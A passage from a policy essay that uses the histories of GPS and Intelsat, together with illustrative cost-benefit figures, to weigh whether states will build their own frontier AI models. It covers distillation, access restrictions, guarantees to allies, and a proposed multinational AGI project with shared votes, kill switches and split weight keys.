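Data from Fable 5 could therefore have helped only with the last stages of K3's training. According to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's progress and credits its own design. 佘 adds that Moonshot still improved on K3 after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This suggests that Moonshot can do more than copy, though the defences may not have stopped all distillation.

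In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the estimate is that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less computing power. That is a large saving, but leading American companies have around ten times as much computing power as many of their followers. If distillation cut a follower's needs to a quarter, the leader would still have an effective advantage of

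10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 times

Distillation also helps a follower catch up more than overtake. Models learn much of their reasoning by trial and error, and a developer cannot fully replace that process with answers from another developer's model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that imitation tends to break down over long tasks, and says it is still unclear how much of a model's value a rival can extract.

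Even a partial saving creates a problem that the United States never had with GPS. The more widely a leader offers its best model, the more material it gives to anyone building a rival, which lowers their cost C. The leader can block suspicious customers, conceal the model's reasoning or withhold its best model from foreign users. Each measure makes the offer less useful to honest foreign users and gives their governments another reason to want their own model.

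### Who would still build

In the earlier calculation, a government builds its own system if S + p × L + G > C, where S is the value of what the foreign service does not provide, p × L is the expected loss from a cut-off, G is the gain to industry and prestige, and C is the cost. AI models become outdated quickly, so five years is a more sensible period than twenty. The numbers below are invented and in billions of dollars, with C, the cost of staying near the frontier for five years, set at 150.

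| | S | p | L | G | Total | Builds at a cost of 150? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic rival | 60 | 50% | 300 | 40 | 250 | Yes |
| Large ally | 10 | 10% | 300 | 40 | 80 | No |
| Small state | 1 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 3 | No |

The strategic rival builds because it expects to lose access in the crisis for which it most wants AI. A better offer would not change this. If the leader gave the rival everything it wanted in peacetime, S would fall to zero, but the total would still be 190.

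Nobody has offered China free access to advanced AI, so its AI programme does not show how it would respond to such an offer. American AI companies restrict access by location, and the NSA, CISA and FBI describe Chinese developers using middlemen to get around those restrictions. China built BeiDou even though it could use the open GPS signal freely, so there is little reason to expect it to give up its own AI programme in return for access that it would trust even less.

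The large ally does better by relying on the leader. It would build at the frontier only if it put the chance of a cut-off above one in three:

10 + p × 300 + 40 = 150, so p ≈ 33%

It has a cheaper way to protect itself, which resembles Japan's regional satellite system. Suppose it spends 15 on chips and engineers to run and adapt an open-weight model, and this would prevent 70% of the damage from a cut-off. The expected saving is

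0.10 × 0.70 × 300 = 21

so the cheaper project is worthwhile even though a frontier model is not. Growing dependence could change the ally's decision, as it did in the GPS example. If its hospitals, armed forces and companies came to rely on American models so heavily that a cut-off would cost 1,200, the total would rise to 10 + 120 + 40 = 170 and it would build. Good open-weight models slow this process because they give users something to fall back on.

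A small state cannot come close to 150 on any plausible numbers. It can run an open-weight model, buy access to a closed one or, if it is rich, buy chips. An agreement reached in November allows Qatar to import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Running the chips at home would give Qatar more control than a subscription, but it would still need American approval to buy the next generation.

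A company weighs the decision differently from a government, because most of the damage from a cut-off would fall on other people. It builds a rival if it expects sales to cover its costs. Free GPS left private competitors with almost nothing to sell, whereas the leading AI companies charge for their best models, so a newcomer can undercut them. Amazon released Ergo even though, as an investor in Anthropic, it presumably has good access to Claude.

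If a government paid to make the best model free for everyone, private rivals would lose much of this income, which is what Galileo's investors feared would happen to them. Some rivals might still release their models' weights. Krywko explains that open weights let other organisations host Kimi K3 on their own computers, which can spread the model much further than Moonshot's limited capacity would allow.

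### Access, guarantees and shared control

GPS is a full test of only one kind of offer, access backed by the provider's own laws and policies. The United States never gave foreign users a guarantee they could enforce. Its 2004 agreement with the European Union came closest, but did not bar it from jamming or switching off the open signal. It also refused Europe a share in controlling the satellites.

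Chicago Policy Review proposes that the United States and its allies agree in advance on which AI capabilities each ally receives, when Washington may restrict them and how allies are protected from a sudden withdrawal. Washington would withdraw access only in an emergency. In return, allies would accept common security standards, report incidents and limit who else can use the models.

Such an agreement could matter to an ally that is close to building its own models. If it lowered the chance of a cut-off for the heavily dependent ally above from 10% to 5%, the total would fall from 170 to 110 and the ally would keep relying on American models. The exception for emergencies weakens the agreement, because the United States would probably decide what counts as one. In June, the Commerce Department treated a disputed jailbreak as urgent enough to cut off every ally. A guarantee is therefore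 more likely to protect allies in a trade dispute than in a security crisis.

The ally would be safer running a copy of the model on computers it controls, since the copy would keep working if Washington broke its promise. But the provider could no longer monitor how people used that copy or refuse particular users, and someone might steal the weights. To give an ally a guarantee it could fully trust, Washington would have to give up much of the control it wants to keep.

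The best precedent for shared control is Intelsat, a worldwide communications satellite network owned jointly by its members. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how the United States founded Intelsat with Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but it needed at least another 12.5% from other members for fourteen kinds of important decision. A reply in an online discussion of the paper argues that countries inside a joint AI project would lose their incentive to develop frontier AI themselves.

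Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union launched a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat seems to have fared better than GPS, though shared control may not be the only reason. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival but found they lacked the technology. The first agreements also ruled out separate regional systems, and armed forces had their own satellites, so Intelsat did not have to meet their needs.

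As Intelsat's other members grew more capable, they wanted more control. New agreements in 1973 capped the American share of the votes at 40% and made it easier to set up regional systems, several of which were competing with Intelsat by the 1980s. Shared control seems to have delayed rival systems among allies, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building one.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The tentative plan has nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. All members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone.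 Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six founders, so any four founders other than the United States could block them.

Countries outside the project would get cheap but restricted access and a share of the equity if they agreed not to train frontier models. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade. GPS never came with such a condition, and Europeans used it every day while they built Galileo. A country that trained its own frontier models would have to pay for them and also lose access to the project's, which could be decisive for a large ally or a small state. The condition would affect China less, because it has little official access to American models to lose.

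The plan also gives every founding government access to kill switches for the project's data centres, so an ally could stop the United States from running the system alone. But a government that fears a cut-off needs the power to keep a model running, and nine governments with kill switches might interrupt the service more often than one would.

The arrangements for the model's weights come closer to what such a government needs. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and six founders acting together could unlock them. Six of America's eight partners could therefore unlock the weights even if Washington objected. But they could not win the vote to release the model without American support, because all the members other than the United States would together hold at most 48% of the votes. They would have to break the agreement to restore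 a service that Washington had stopped.
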